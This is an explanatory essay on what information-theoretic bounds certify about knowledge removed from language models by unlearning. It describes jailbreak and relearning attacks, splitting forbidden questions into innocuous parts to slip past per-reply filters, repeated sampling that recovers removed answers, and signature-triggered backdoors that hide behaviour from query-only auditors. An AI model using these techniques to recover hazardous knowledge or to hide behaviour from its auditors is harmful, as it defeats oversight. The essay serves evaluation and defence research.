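# What information-theoretic bounds can and cannot certify about removed capabilities

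## What does it mean to say that a model has lost a capability?

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge or abilities. Interest in it grew out of privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask a company to delete their data, and a company that has already trained a model on that data must then decide what to do about the model. Copyrighted books raised the same problem. More recently, developers have used unlearning to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Some methods come with a mathematical upper bound on how much information the model's outputs reveal about the removed material. How much assurance such a bound gives depends on where in the model it applies and what an attacker can do.

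A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The forget set is the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set is the data whose influence should stay. In principle, the best way to unlearn is to train again from scratch on the retain set alone. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) treats the resulting model, the reference model, as the target that any cheaper method should imitate. Retraining a large model usually costs too much, so most methods fine-tune the existing one, continuing its training briefly on a small amount of data.

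Gradient difference runs training in reverse on the forget set, which raises the model's prediction error there, and trains normally on the retain set. Zhang and colleagues' negative preference optimisation also lowers the probability of the forget-set answers, but its updates shrink once an answer has become unlikely. Plain reversed training lacks this safeguard, and the model soon produces gibberish. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) as pushing the model's internal activations on forget-set text towards a random vector while keeping those on retain-set text close to their original values.

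Three benchmarks recur in this literature. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes 200 invented authors, with 20 question-answer pairs about each, written with the help of GPT-4. Models are trained on all the pairs and then have to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. Because the authors do not exist, the experimenters know exactly where the model's knowledge of them came from, and can test whether the unlearned model resembles one that never saw those authors. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It tests whether the model continues a passage word for word, whether it answers questions about the content, and whether an outsider can tell that the text was in the training data. It also includes three measures of side effects and practicality. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) contains about 4,000 four-option questions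 in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It leaves out the most sensitive material, so the questions serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

### Answers, hidden states and weights

All three benchmarks score the model's outputs. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) illustrates why that may not be enough. In its example, the owner of a neural network that recognises handwritten digits deletes "9" from the list of possible outputs, so every image of a 9 now yields some other digit at random. The rest of the network may still distinguish nines from other digits.

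A language model has the same structure on a larger scale. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) divides a single step of text generation into a chain. The network first turns the prompt into a hidden state, which is a vector of activations. A final layer, the decoder, then turns that vector into a score for every word or word-piece in the vocabulary, and the model picks the next one at random according to those scores. Knowledge can therefore be missing from the answers but still present in the hidden state, if the decoder does not use the relevant direction in the vector. Researchers look for such knowledge by training a probe, a small model that extracts information from hidden states.

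Whether a model seems to have lost the answers also depends on how it is tested. A model may choose the wrong letter in a multiple-choice test and still give the text of the right option the highest probability. Anthropic researchers found this pattern in more than half of the unlearned models they examined, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports on a controlled study showing that changing the questions can also change the verdict.

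Hidden states are also limited because they exist only for a particular prompt. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that probes on RMU models reach low accuracy, yet jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a safeguard) can still extract the knowledge from the same models. This is probably because RMU scrambles activations when the text looks hazardous, and a differently worded prompt avoids the scrambling. The weights produce the hidden states for every prompt, including untried ones, so knowledge that is absent from the weights is absent from the model.

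### Counting in bits

To say how much is missing from each place, researchers borrow the vocabulary of information theory. Take a question with four options, and an observer who has no idea which is right. The observer's uncertainty about the answer Y is its entropy,

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

which for four probabilities of one quarter comes to 2 bits: two well-chosen yes-or-no questions would settle the matter. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.)

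Mutual information is the amount by which an observation Z reduces that uncertainty. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, write it as the uncertainty before seeing Z minus the uncertainty after, I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z). A hint that rules out two of the four options carries 1 bit. A model that picks the right option 70 per cent of the time, and spreads its mistakes evenly, leaves about 1.36 of the original 2 bits of uncertainty, so its choice carries about 0.64 bits.

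However, a model's answers can be wrong and still carry information about the right ones. A model that always picks the option after the right one (and A when the right one is D) scores zero, but its choice carries the full 2 bits, because anyone who spots the pattern can reverse it. If the model instead avoids the right option and chooses at random among the other three, its choice still carries 0.42 bits. Even a model that scores exactly 25 per cent, the level of blind guessing, can leak information if its errors follow a pattern. An output bound, which is an upper limit on how much information a model's answers carry about the removed knowledge, is therefore a stronger statement than a low test score.

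Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions p and q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log₂ (p(y) / q(y)).

The divergence between two distributions is zero only when they are identical. Let p be what the observer believes after seeing the choice of the 70-per-cent model (0.7 on one option, 0.1 on each of the others) and q the even distribution the observer started with. The divergence is 0.64 bits, the same figure as above, because mutual information is the average divergence between belief after an observation and belief before it. The divergence depends on the order of p and q. If p puts all its probability on one option and q is even, the divergence is 2 bits. Swapping them makes it infinite, because the even distribution allows three options to which the other gives probability zero. In work on unlearning, p and q usually describe the unlearned model and the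 reference model.

The theorem that ties the three places together is the data processing inequality: processing a quantity cannot add information about its source. For a prompt that does not itself give the answer away, the model computes its hidden states from the weights, and its reply from the hidden states. So

I(Y; reply) ≤ I(Y; hidden states) ≤ I(Y; weights).

If a model's weights carry no information about the removed knowledge, neither do its outputs, but the weights may still carry that information even when the outputs carry none. Golatkar and colleagues prove the corresponding result for KL divergence, and it holds for any "readout function" that an attacker might apply to the weights, not only for prompting. A weight bound, which is an upper limit on the information the weights carry about the removed knowledge, therefore limits what any such function can reveal.

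### Why one set of weights is not enough

Mutual information is difficult to apply to a single released model. The model's weights are fixed numbers, and a fact such as the founding year of the World Health Organization (WHO), 1948, is fixed too. A quantity with only one possible value has zero entropy, and therefore zero mutual information with everything else. Morris and colleagues note that nobody can measure entropy from one trained model and one dataset. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) starts from the same observation, that the usual measures become degenerate once training ends because the weights are then fixed.

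The usual solution is to imagine many training runs. Deeb and Roger use the example of the year the WHO was founded, 1948, with 1949 as the alternative. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the training text gives 1948 or 1949, training and unlearning proceed as normal, and someone who sees only the final weights has to guess the toss. The weights carry 1 bit about the year if they allow a correct guess every time, and none if the 1948 and 1949 runs differ only through the ordinary randomness of training. Deeb and Roger essentially define removal as the second case.

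Nobody carries out this experiment on a large commercial model. Its result would also describe the whole procedure of training and unlearning, not just the one file that the developer releases. The result also depends on the coin's odds. The year carries 1 bit of information if the odds are even, but only 0.08 bits if the observer was already 99 per cent sure of 1948. In the second case, a certificate reading "at most 0.1 bits" would hold even for weights that revealed the year completely. A bound in bits therefore means little unless its author specifies what varies and how likely each possibility is.

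Papers differ in what they vary. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) draws whole datasets from an "analysis distribution". Reisizadeh and colleagues hold the weights fixed and vary the prompts, so their measure of what the hidden states contain does not directly show whether different facts would have produced different weights. Achille and colleagues let the analyst choose the distributions, and compare this to choosing a unit of measurement. The choice hardly matters at the extremes. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) contrasts weights that memorise the entire dataset with weights that are constant or pure noise, which contain no information about the data and are useless.

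Morris and colleagues instead use compression, measuring how many bits shorter a description of a text becomes when the model is available to help decode it. This measure applies to a single model and a single text. The exact quantity, which goes back to the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is uncomputable, so they estimate it from the probabilities that the model assigns. On random data, their GPT-style models could store roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, about 2,200 parameters could store the answer key to all of WMDP, which is around 8,000 bits, and models commonly have billions of parameters. An answer key contains much less information than the knowledge behind it, but the comparison suggests how little a model has to retain to pass the test.

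### What an attacker can reach

Developers offer access to their models in three main ways. Users with query access send prompts and read replies, sometimes with probabilities attached, and the provider can monitor the traffic. Users of a fine-tuning service also submit training data, which the provider can screen, and then query the modified model, whose weights stay on the provider's machines. Users who download the weights can read hidden states, train probes, edit parameters and fine-tune by any method, without monitoring by the provider. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), a release policy statement from the AI company Thinking Machines, treats monitored access and hosted fine-tuning as stages on the way to open release, and stresses that open release is irreversible. The company also says that reducing dangerous capabilities that depend on knowledge is an active research question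 without an established solution.

An output bound applies most directly to a user who can only send queries. Once an attacker can change the weights, the bound may no longer describe the model that answers. Li and colleagues had closed models in mind. The provider would unlearn before serving the model, as a defence against jailbreaks and against harmful fine-tuning through its own service. Golatkar and colleagues defined forgetting for an attacker who holds the weights, reasoning that no one yet knew how much could be recovered from inputs and outputs alone.

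### Extraction and relearning

A relearning attack fine-tunes an unlearned model to bring back removed knowledge. The term covers two different things, one of which is extraction, which means recovering the knowledge from the model without supplying it. Suppose a developer has unlearned the dates of a few hundred historical events, including the founding of the WHO. An attacker fine-tunes the model on the dates of other events from the same list, and the model then answers "1948" when asked about the WHO. The attacker never supplied that date, and the other dates don't help anyone guess it, so it must have been in the weights. A jailbreak that gets the same answer by prompting alone is also extraction.

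Now suppose the attacker fine-tunes the model on an encyclopedia article that gives the year. The model again answers "1948", but so would a model whose earlier training data never mentioned the WHO. This is called relearning, which means restoring an ability by training on data that itself teaches it.

The data processing inequality limits extraction. If neither the weights nor the attacker's data carry any information about the year, no amount of fine-tuning will produce it except by luck. The inequality places no such limit on relearning, because the missing information comes from outside the model. A defender can hope that relearning will be slow, but its speed depends on how training proceeds from a given starting point. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, construct a case in which the released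 model contains no information about the capability, by the measures they study, yet recovers it in one training step.

Many real attacks mix the two, because the attacker trains on a sample of the forget set and tests on questions that overlap with it. Deeb and Roger separated them by splitting the facts at random, letting the attacker train on one part, and measuring accuracy only on the other. The design works if the facts are independent. Their test for independence is that training on the first part should not raise accuracy on the second in a model that never learned either. Their attack recovered most of the lost accuracy on facts learned in the original training run.

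### Facts and skills

That check is easy to meet for dates but hard for much of what people mean by a capability. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that states the 31-digit value of 2¹⁰⁰. Deleting the text would not stop a model that can multiply from working out the number. The answer has no entropy for an observer who can do arithmetic. The only thing left to remove would be the arithmetic itself, which has many other uses.

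Arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday or whether something was founded in 1948 or 1949, are different because they can't be worked out from general knowledge. Deeb and Roger restrict their definition of removal to questions about facts like these, which are practically impossible to guess. Before using WMDP, they filtered out questions that tested skills or relied on the same piece of information as another question.

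Most dangerous capabilities require both arbitrary details and general reasoning. Writing a working attack on a computer system, for example, takes details such as the syntax of a programming language or the layout of a file format, and also an ability to reason about programs that any good coding model has. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a low score on WMDP more informative than a high one. They argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker much, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. A low score is weaker evidence for a model that reasons well, since it may be able to derive some of the missing knowledge from what the developer left in. The reference model, which never saw the forget set, could do the same, so even perfect unlearning of the data might not remove the skill.

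## What does a bound on a model's outputs promise?

An output bound has to specify an attacker, because what an attacker can learn depends on how many queries they make and how much of each output they see. *Forgetting Outside the Box* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2020) follows the same researchers' work on forgetting in the weights and also studies image classifiers. Its attacker sends n images to the network and sees the final activations for each, which are the scores for every class rather than just the winning label. The attacker also knows the training algorithm and the whole retain set. Only the forget set is hidden, and the analysis treats it as a random draw from the population that supplied the data.

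The bound should limit the mutual information between the forget set and the activations on those n queries. By the data processing inequality, the same limit then applies to anyone who sees only what is computed from those activations, such as a user who gets only the label.

### Comparing the model with one that never saw the data

This mutual information is difficult to compute for a deep network, so Golatkar and colleagues replace it with something larger that they can calculate:

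I(forget set; activations) ≤ average of KL(unlearned model's activations ‖ reference model's activations).

Each possible forget set gives a distribution of activations, and the mutual information is the average divergence of these distributions from their mean. The average divergence from any other fixed distribution is larger. The reference model's activations don't depend on the forget set, so the average divergence from their distribution is an upper bound on the mutual information. If the unlearned model's activations always match the reference model's, this bound is zero and the queries reveal nothing about the forget set.

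Training is also random, so the same data can produce very different weights. A second lemma therefore compares two models trained from the same random seed, one with the forget set and one without, and averages over seeds. This bound is looser, but an experimenter can estimate it from pairs of trained models.

The drawback is that someone has to train the reference model, which is the work unlearning is supposed to avoid. In *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, Xu and Strohmer (2025) raise the related objection that an outsider who has only the released model cannot check a claim about its distance from an unpublished retrained model.

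### The closed form for Gaussian noise

The unlearning procedure in *Forgetting Outside the Box* has two steps. It first shifts the weights towards an estimate of where training on the retain set alone would have put them, and then adds Gaussian noise to hide the remaining difference. If the noise is small, the activations depend almost linearly on the weights, so they are approximately Gaussian too. For two Gaussian distributions in k dimensions, with means μ and μ₀ and covariance matrices Σ and Σ₀, the standard formula is

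KL = ½ [ (μ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (μ − μ₀) + tr(ΣΣ₀⁻¹) − log |ΣΣ₀⁻¹| − k ],

in nats. Here μ and Σ describe the unlearned model's activations, and μ₀ and Σ₀ the reference model's. The first term measures the gap between their average activations relative to the noise. The other terms compare the shape and size of the noise, and cancel when Σ equals Σ₀.

The bound in the main text of Golatkar and colleagues omits this formula's factor of ½ and adds the log-determinant instead of subtracting it. The proof in their appendix has the minus sign (though not the ½), so the plus is presumably a misprint. Omitting the ½ is harmless because it only doubles the bound, but the wrong sign can make the bound invalid. For a single activation with the same average in both models but half as much noise variance in the unlearned one, the standard formula gives 0.10 nats. The main-text version gives −1.19, which cannot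 be an upper limit on information because information is never negative.

When the noise is the same in both models, only the first term remains. A single activation that differs by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation then leaks at most 0.005 nats, or about 0.007 bits. If it differs by one standard deviation, the limit is 0.72 bits. For a real network, these limits are estimates rather than proven bounds, because the activations are only approximately linear in the weights.

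The same formula applied to the weights gives a weight bound, which is usually much larger. Many settings of a network's weights produce the same outputs, so the unlearned and reference models can have very different weights and still answer alike. The weight bound also covers more dimensions, because it compares every parameter, while the output bound compares a few scores per query.

Similar activations do not guarantee a small bound, however, because the formula divides the gap between them by the noise in the reference model's activations. If an attacker finds an image on which that noise is tiny, even a small gap can be revealing. A low bound on one set of queries therefore does not guarantee a low bound on untested prompts.

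### What the experiments measured

Golatkar and colleagues tested two image networks, All-CNN and ResNet-18. They pretrained each on a larger dataset and then fine-tuned it on 500 images, 100 from each of five classes. The images came from either CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, or Lacuna-10, which contains faces. They then tried to make each network forget 25 images from one class. They also ran experiments on TinyImageNet, another set of photographs.

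The paper plots the measured bounds on remaining information against test error as noise increases. More noise lowered both the weight bound and the output bound but raised test error. At the same test error, the output bound for one query was orders of magnitude below the weight bound, according to the paper. Images from the forget set revealed more about that set than images from the retain set or the test set did, so an average over ordinary queries would understate what a well-chosen query reveals.

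These results show, on networks far smaller than a modern language model, that the bound can be calculated and behaves as the theory predicts. Computing the shift in the weights requires a matrix whose memory use grows with the square of the retain set's size, and Golatkar and colleagues say their method does not yet scale to production.

### Counting only forbidden conclusions

Mutual information measures everything an answer reveals about a question, including harmless conclusions, whereas Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure only the information that helps the attacker. Their attack on a language model behind an interface splits a forbidden question into innocuous-looking parts and combines the answers. No single reply needs to contain anything objectionable, so a filter that checks replies one at a time can pass them all.

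Their measure, impermissible information leakage, compares the attacker's belief in the forbidden answer before and after the exchange. If the belief rises from p to p′, the leakage is

p′ log (p′ / p).

The factor p′ keeps trivial gains from scoring as high as serious ones. An attacker's confidence grows ninefold whether it rises from 10 to 90 per cent or from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent, so the logarithm alone gives 3.17 bits in both cases. Multiplying by p′ gives 2.85 bits in the first case and 0.03 in the second.

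When a question has several forbidden answers, such as every working version of a piece of malware, the expected leakage sums this expression over those answers and averages over the model's possible replies. Ordinary mutual information sums over all answers, so a reply that convinces the attacker of something false and harmless counts as a leak under mutual information but not under Glukhov and colleagues' measure.

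A safeguard sits between the model and the user and may change the model's reply. It is a (k, ε)-information censorship mechanism if the expected leakage from k queries never exceeds ε. This must hold for the worst set of k queries and for every starting belief in a stated collection, so the condition is much more demanding than a test on a list of prompts. It is also hard to verify directly, because there are far too many possible sets of queries to check each one.

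Glukhov and colleagues therefore look for a guarantee on single replies that adds up. Their composition theorem says that if each reply on its own leaks at most ε, then k replies together leak at most

kε + a dependence term.

The dependence term measures how much the replies reveal about one another once the answer to the forbidden question is fixed. It can be large even when each reply alone leaks nothing. Suppose one reply is a random string of digits and another is the secret scrambled with that string. Together they reveal the secret, and the dependence term accounts for all the leakage. If the replies are independent once the answer is fixed, the term is zero and the limit is kε.

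The proof has a gap, though. Its last step drops a term because mutual information cannot be negative, but this measure sums over only the forbidden answers, and such a partial sum can be negative. For example, suppose an attacker starts out 70 per cent sure of the forbidden answer. Each reply contains a telltale word half the time if that answer is right and never if it is wrong, and the replies are otherwise independent. One reply leaks 0.048 bits by this measure, but two leak 0.108 bits, more than double, even though the dependence term is zero. The theorem holds for ordinary mutual information, so a provider who wants to add up leakage across queries is safer using that.

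### Paying for the limit with blank replies

One safeguard that meets the per-reply condition is randomised response, adapted from a survey technique that protects people who answer sensitive questions. It returns the model's real reply with probability t, and otherwise returns a safe string, such as an empty one. Glukhov and colleagues set t to the permitted leakage divided by the worst leakage any single query could cause, capped at 1.

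If the most revealing reply would leak half a bit and the provider allows 0.05 bits per query, the model answers one query in ten. To keep the total over 100 queries to half a bit, assuming the leakage adds up, it could answer only one in a hundred. The provider also has to know in advance an upper limit on what the model would reveal in response to any query.

Randomised response also makes the model less useful to honest users. If blank replies are worthless to them, the model keeps only a fraction t of its usefulness wherever the safeguard operates. A cleverer mechanism could do better, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit on how much information any such mechanism can give a legitimate user. The limit is strict when the user wants to know nearly the same thing as the attacker, as a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner might. Randomised response makes the interface less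 informative but leaves the model unchanged, so anyone who runs the model without the interface gets every reply.

### Training a model to leak less

Two papers from 2025 instead put the information measure into the training objective, so that unlearning changes the model's weights. Xu and Strohmer give the general theory, and *Forgetting-MarI* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. Both aim to remove marginal information, meaning what the forget set adds to the retain set. If two newspapers report the same event and a model must unlearn one of the articles, it should lose that article's phrasing and exclusive details but retain the fact that the event happened.

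Marginal information is defined through a guessing game. A fair coin chooses between two pools of text: the retain set alone, or the retain and forget sets together. The model processes text from the chosen pool and produces distributions over the next word-piece. An observer sees one word-piece drawn from the average of those distributions, along with its position, and guesses which pool it came from. The marginal information I is the mutual information between what the observer sees and the coin flip. Training minimises I plus a penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour on the retain set.

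Proposition 2.1 of *Forgetting-MarI* turns I into a limit on the best possible observer. With a fair coin and information in bits,

accuracy ≤ 1 − h⁻¹(1 − I),

where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, and h⁻¹ gives the value of p below one half. At I = 0 the observer can only guess, and is right half the time. At 0.01 bits the ceiling is 56 per cent, and at 0.1 bits it is 68 per cent.

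This limit is mathematically sound, but it concerns the identity of the pool, not the removed facts. It also depends partly on the size of the forget set. If the forget set makes up a tenth of the mixed pool, nine out of ten draws from that pool are indistinguishable from draws from the other one. Even if the observer could recognise every word-piece from the forget set, they would identify the pool correctly only 55 per cent of the time. A low detection rate may therefore mean only that the forget set is small.

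Averaging causes a more serious problem. Suppose both sets consist of multiple-choice questions with the right answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. A model that answers every question correctly, including those in the forget set, will produce each letter a quarter of the time in both sets, so its answers contribute nothing to the marginal information I. This happens because the observer in the game, unlike a real attacker, does not see the question.

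Another theorem by Xu and colleagues limits how much the model's average prediction error on an individual forget-set passage can change when a retain-set passage supplies the context instead. The limit is proportional to √I divided by the smallest probability the model gives to any word-piece in the passage. If that probability is 0.001, the two sets are equal in size and I is only 0.0001 nats, the limit is about 57 nats per word-piece. But the gap can't exceed 6.9 nats anyway, because no probability in the calculation is below 0.001. For ordinary text, which contains many unlikely words, the theorem may rule out nothing.

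The experiments are more encouraging than the theorems. Xu and colleagues used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B (about a billion), with text from a Harry Potter novel and *Careless People*, a memoir published after Llama's release. They ran a detector that uses a model's word probabilities to judge whether a text was in its training data. It performed about as well on the unlearned model as on a reference model never trained on the forget set. The method also did less damage than competing methods. After GPT-2 unlearned sentences about three characters in turn, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia text was 38.5, compared with 61,550 after gradient difference. These results are good evidence about one detector and two small models, but they do not follow from the proved bounds.

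Xu and Strohmer argue that their criterion has a practical advantage because an auditor can check it with the released model and the original data, without a retrained model. But meeting the criterion is not equivalent to matching the reference model. Their theorem connecting the two requires both models to predict the retain set well, and it adds a term for how differently the reference model responds to the two pools. This term is needed because, for example, a model that has never seen a French novel will still respond differently to French and English text.

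Papers on later objectives make similar claims. *Decouple to Forget* (2026) trains a model to prefer a safe answer to a leaky one and states that this reduces an upper bound on the leaked information. A guarantee that training lowers the bound does not establish its final value, which a certificate would have to include.

### Turning bits into success rates

A limit in bits becomes useful once it says how often an attacker will succeed. Suppose a model may still hold a 20-bit secret, meaning one of 2²⁰, or about a million, equally likely values. An attacker may send 100 queries, and each reply adds at most 0.05 bits to what the earlier ones have revealed. The total is at most

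100 × 0.05 = 5 bits.

Fano's inequality, a standard result from the 1950s, limits how well anyone can guess a secret from partial information. In its simple form,

chance of success ≤ (information + 1) / (size of the secret),

with both quantities in bits. Here that gives (5 + 1) / 20, or 30 per cent.

The 30 per cent ceiling is this high because the 5 bits are an average, and the bound has to allow for uneven leakage. An attacker who learned exactly five of the twenty binary digits would still face 32,768 possibilities. But a model that reveals the entire secret a quarter of the time, and nothing otherwise, leaks the same 5 bits on average, and its attacker succeeds 25 per cent of the time. For a password, a 30 per cent ceiling would be a poor guarantee, even though 0.05 bits per query sounds tiny.

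Any bound on average information lets some outputs reveal more than the average. By Xu and Strohmer's formula for their guessing game, an average of 0.0002 nats still allows about a fifth of outputs to shift the observer's odds by more than 22 per cent.

For a secret with few possible values, the simple form of Fano's inequality is too blunt. Take a four-option question whose answer the attacker does not know at all, and a reply that carries at most 0.02 bits about it. Fano's simple form gives a ceiling of 51 per cent. Pinsker's inequality, which converts KL divergence into a difference in probabilities, does better. Xu and Strohmer use it in an averaged form that fits this case:

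accuracy ≤ 1/4 + √(I / 2),

with I in nats. Since 0.02 bits is 0.0139 nats, the square root comes to 0.083, and the ceiling is about 33 per cent. This is close to the truth: a model that is right 32.5 per cent of the time and spreads its errors evenly leaks almost exactly 0.02 bits.

The ceiling rises quickly with more replies. Ten replies that each add 0.02 bits allow 0.2 bits in total and accuracy of up to 51 per cent. After a hundred replies the limit is 2 bits, which is enough to determine the whole answer.

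Both examples use ordinary mutual information, while the ε of Glukhov and colleagues bounds a measure that leaves out whatever the attacker learns about permitted answers. Their measure is therefore never larger than the mutual information, so a bound on mutual information also bounds their measure. But the mutual information can exceed ε, so using ε in its place would not justify the Fano or Pinsker figures.

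### A fixed model, queries only, and not too many of them

An output bound applies to a provider that keeps the weights on its own machines, serves one fixed model and limits how many questions each attacker can ask. The guarantee can be strong because, by the data processing inequality, it covers any method of analysing the replies, including methods nobody has invented yet. If the bound holds for the worst possible set of queries, it also covers clever prompts.

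The model has to stay fixed because fine-tuning produces a different model, and the bound might not apply to that one. Even a customer who never changes the weights may have saved answers from before the unlearning, and no property of the new model can remove those answers.

The restriction to queries matters because a model's hidden states can still encode information that its outputs don't reveal. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove this for a simplified decoder. Golatkar and colleagues themselves say that merely hiding or blurring outputs is not proper forgetting.

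The number of queries has to be limited because leakage accumulates. In the 20-bit example, the Fano ceiling reaches 100 per cent at 380 queries, and from then on the bound rules nothing out. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) gives the minimum number of queries an attacker needs as log(1/error rate) divided by the information leaked per query, so halving the leakage per query doubles that minimum.

Repeating a question can also count as a new query. In *Forgetting Outside the Box*, the noise goes into the weights once, so the same image always gets the same scores and repeating a query reveals nothing new. A language model usually samples its words at random, and each new sample may reveal more. *Leak@k* (2025) found that unlearned models which seemed safe when they gave only their most probable answer leaked when testers sampled many answers. A provider's query limit must therefore count samples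 as well as prompts, and it must hold across accounts, since ten customers with 100 queries each can pool their replies. Golatkar and colleagues leave open whether unlimited queries would eventually reveal as much as the weights.

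## Does the bound cover prompts that nobody tested?

An output bound may limit leakage on every possible prompt, or only on average over some collection of prompts. For a fixed model and a capped number of queries, a low enough limit on every prompt rules out recovery by any wording. A low average can still allow a few prompts to reveal the answer. For example, if a model's replies to a four-option question leak 0.001 bits on average over the test prompts, one prompt in 2,000 could reveal the whole answer (2 bits) while the rest reveal nothing. An attacker needs only one such prompt, and can post it online for others to use.

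It isn't always obvious from a theorem whether it limits the worst case or the average. The censorship condition of Glukhov and colleagues covers the worst set of queries. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove a limit on what the next word-piece reveals about a sensitive answer. They bound the leakage for each context (the prompt plus the text generated so far) and then average over contexts, so their theorem allows an unusual context to leak more than the final figure.

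A measured average is weaker still, because it comes from a finite sample. If a tester draws a billion prompts at random and none leaks, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three in a billion prompts from the same source would leak. That estimate doesn't cover attackers' prompts, which don't come from the tester's source.

### A model with a lock

Consider a developer who has unlearned nothing and has simply put a lock on the model. The locked model answers dangerous questions only when the prompt contains one particular 128-bit string, and otherwise refuses. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If a tester sends a billion prompts, each containing a different random string, the chance that any of them opens the lock is

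10⁹ / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³⁰.

The model will pass because its average leakage on a four-option question, over random strings, is about 6 × 10⁻³⁹ bits. A certificate quoting that average would be true, but anyone who has the right string still gets every answer on the first attempt. A worst-case bound would have to cover the prompt containing that string, so for this model it could not be lower than the full 2 bits.

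*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) treats the general case, in which a fraction ε of the test prompts contains a trigger. The chance that m independent tests all miss it is

(1 − ε)ᵐ.

If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, 100,000 tests will miss it about 90 per cent of the time. No statistical analysis of the replies can make up for this, because a safe model and an unsafe one give identical replies whenever the trigger is absent. The paper proves a lower bound on the error of any estimate of the model's risk in use. Extra testing lowers that bound by at most a sixth until the number of tests, m, reaches 1/(6ε), where ε is the fraction of prompts that contain the trigger. In this example, that is about 167,000 tests.

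This theorem applies to testers who draw prompts from a fixed source. A tester who adapts can do better if a nearly right prompt gets a slightly more revealing reply, since each reply then helps them choose the next prompt. The lock's replies don't help in this way, because a string with 127 of its 128 bits right gets the same refusal as one with every bit wrong.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

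A tester who can read the model's code might find the string there if the developer stored it. Cryptography can make a hidden behavior harder to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a client, such as a bank, that pays an outside company to train a classifier. A dishonest company can plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets the holder of a secret key change the classifier's decision on any input by altering the input slightly. The paper proves that, for every training procedure, a backdoor can be planted so that no efficient tester who can only query the classifier will detect it. "Efficient" means that the tester's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

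The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Cryptographers routinely rely on this assumption, though nobody has proved it.

The construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. The backdoored classifier treats part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. It changes its decision if the signature is valid and otherwise behaves exactly like the original classifier. The classifier contains the public key but not the secret key, so even someone who reads its complete description cannot efficiently find an input that triggers the backdoor. That reader could still see the signature checker, which this construction does not hide.

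Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for two simple types of network, each with a single hidden layer of random features. Even a tester with all the weights and the training data cannot efficiently tell whether such a network has a backdoor. These results rest on further assumptions that certain problems on high-dimensional grids are hard to solve and that faint patterns in random data are hard to find. They do not cover the much deeper networks behind language models.

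The theorems are about classifiers, but the signature construction could also apply to unlearning. A dishonest developer could keep the original language model alongside the unlearned one and send the original only prompts that carry a valid signature. Every efficient query-only test would then measure only the unlearned model. To establish a worst-case bound, auditors who do not trust the developer would need evidence about how the developer built the system or what its weights contain.

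An honest developer has less to worry about, because ordinary unlearning is very unlikely to produce a signature checker by accident. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that a backdoor planted by tampering with training data would escape a tester who can read the weights, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that such backdoors lack cryptographic protection. The gaps that unlearning leaves by accident should be easier to find than a 128-bit string, and researchers do find them.

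### Asking the same question 64 times

The simplest way to find a gap is to repeat the question. Many benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the likeliest next word-piece. When a model samples instead, temperature makes the probabilities more or less even, and top-p limits the choice to the smallest set of likeliest word-pieces whose probabilities add up to at least p.

The metric leak@k, from *Leak@k*, gives each reply a score between 0 and 1 for how well it matches the removed answer, and takes the expected highest score among k sampled replies:

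leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)].

The usual score on TOFU is the entailment score, which is 1 if a separate model classifies the reply as implying the true answer and 0 if not. With this score, leak@64 is the chance that at least one of 64 replies to a question scores 1, averaged over the questions.

Reisizadeh and colleagues ran this test on a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained to forget 20 of TOFU's invented authors. After negative preference optimisation (NPO), the standard entailment score on the forget set was 18.6 per cent, but leak@64 was 75.9 per cent. Before unlearning, the figures were 26.7 and 84.3 per cent, so someone who asked 64 times would have seen little difference.

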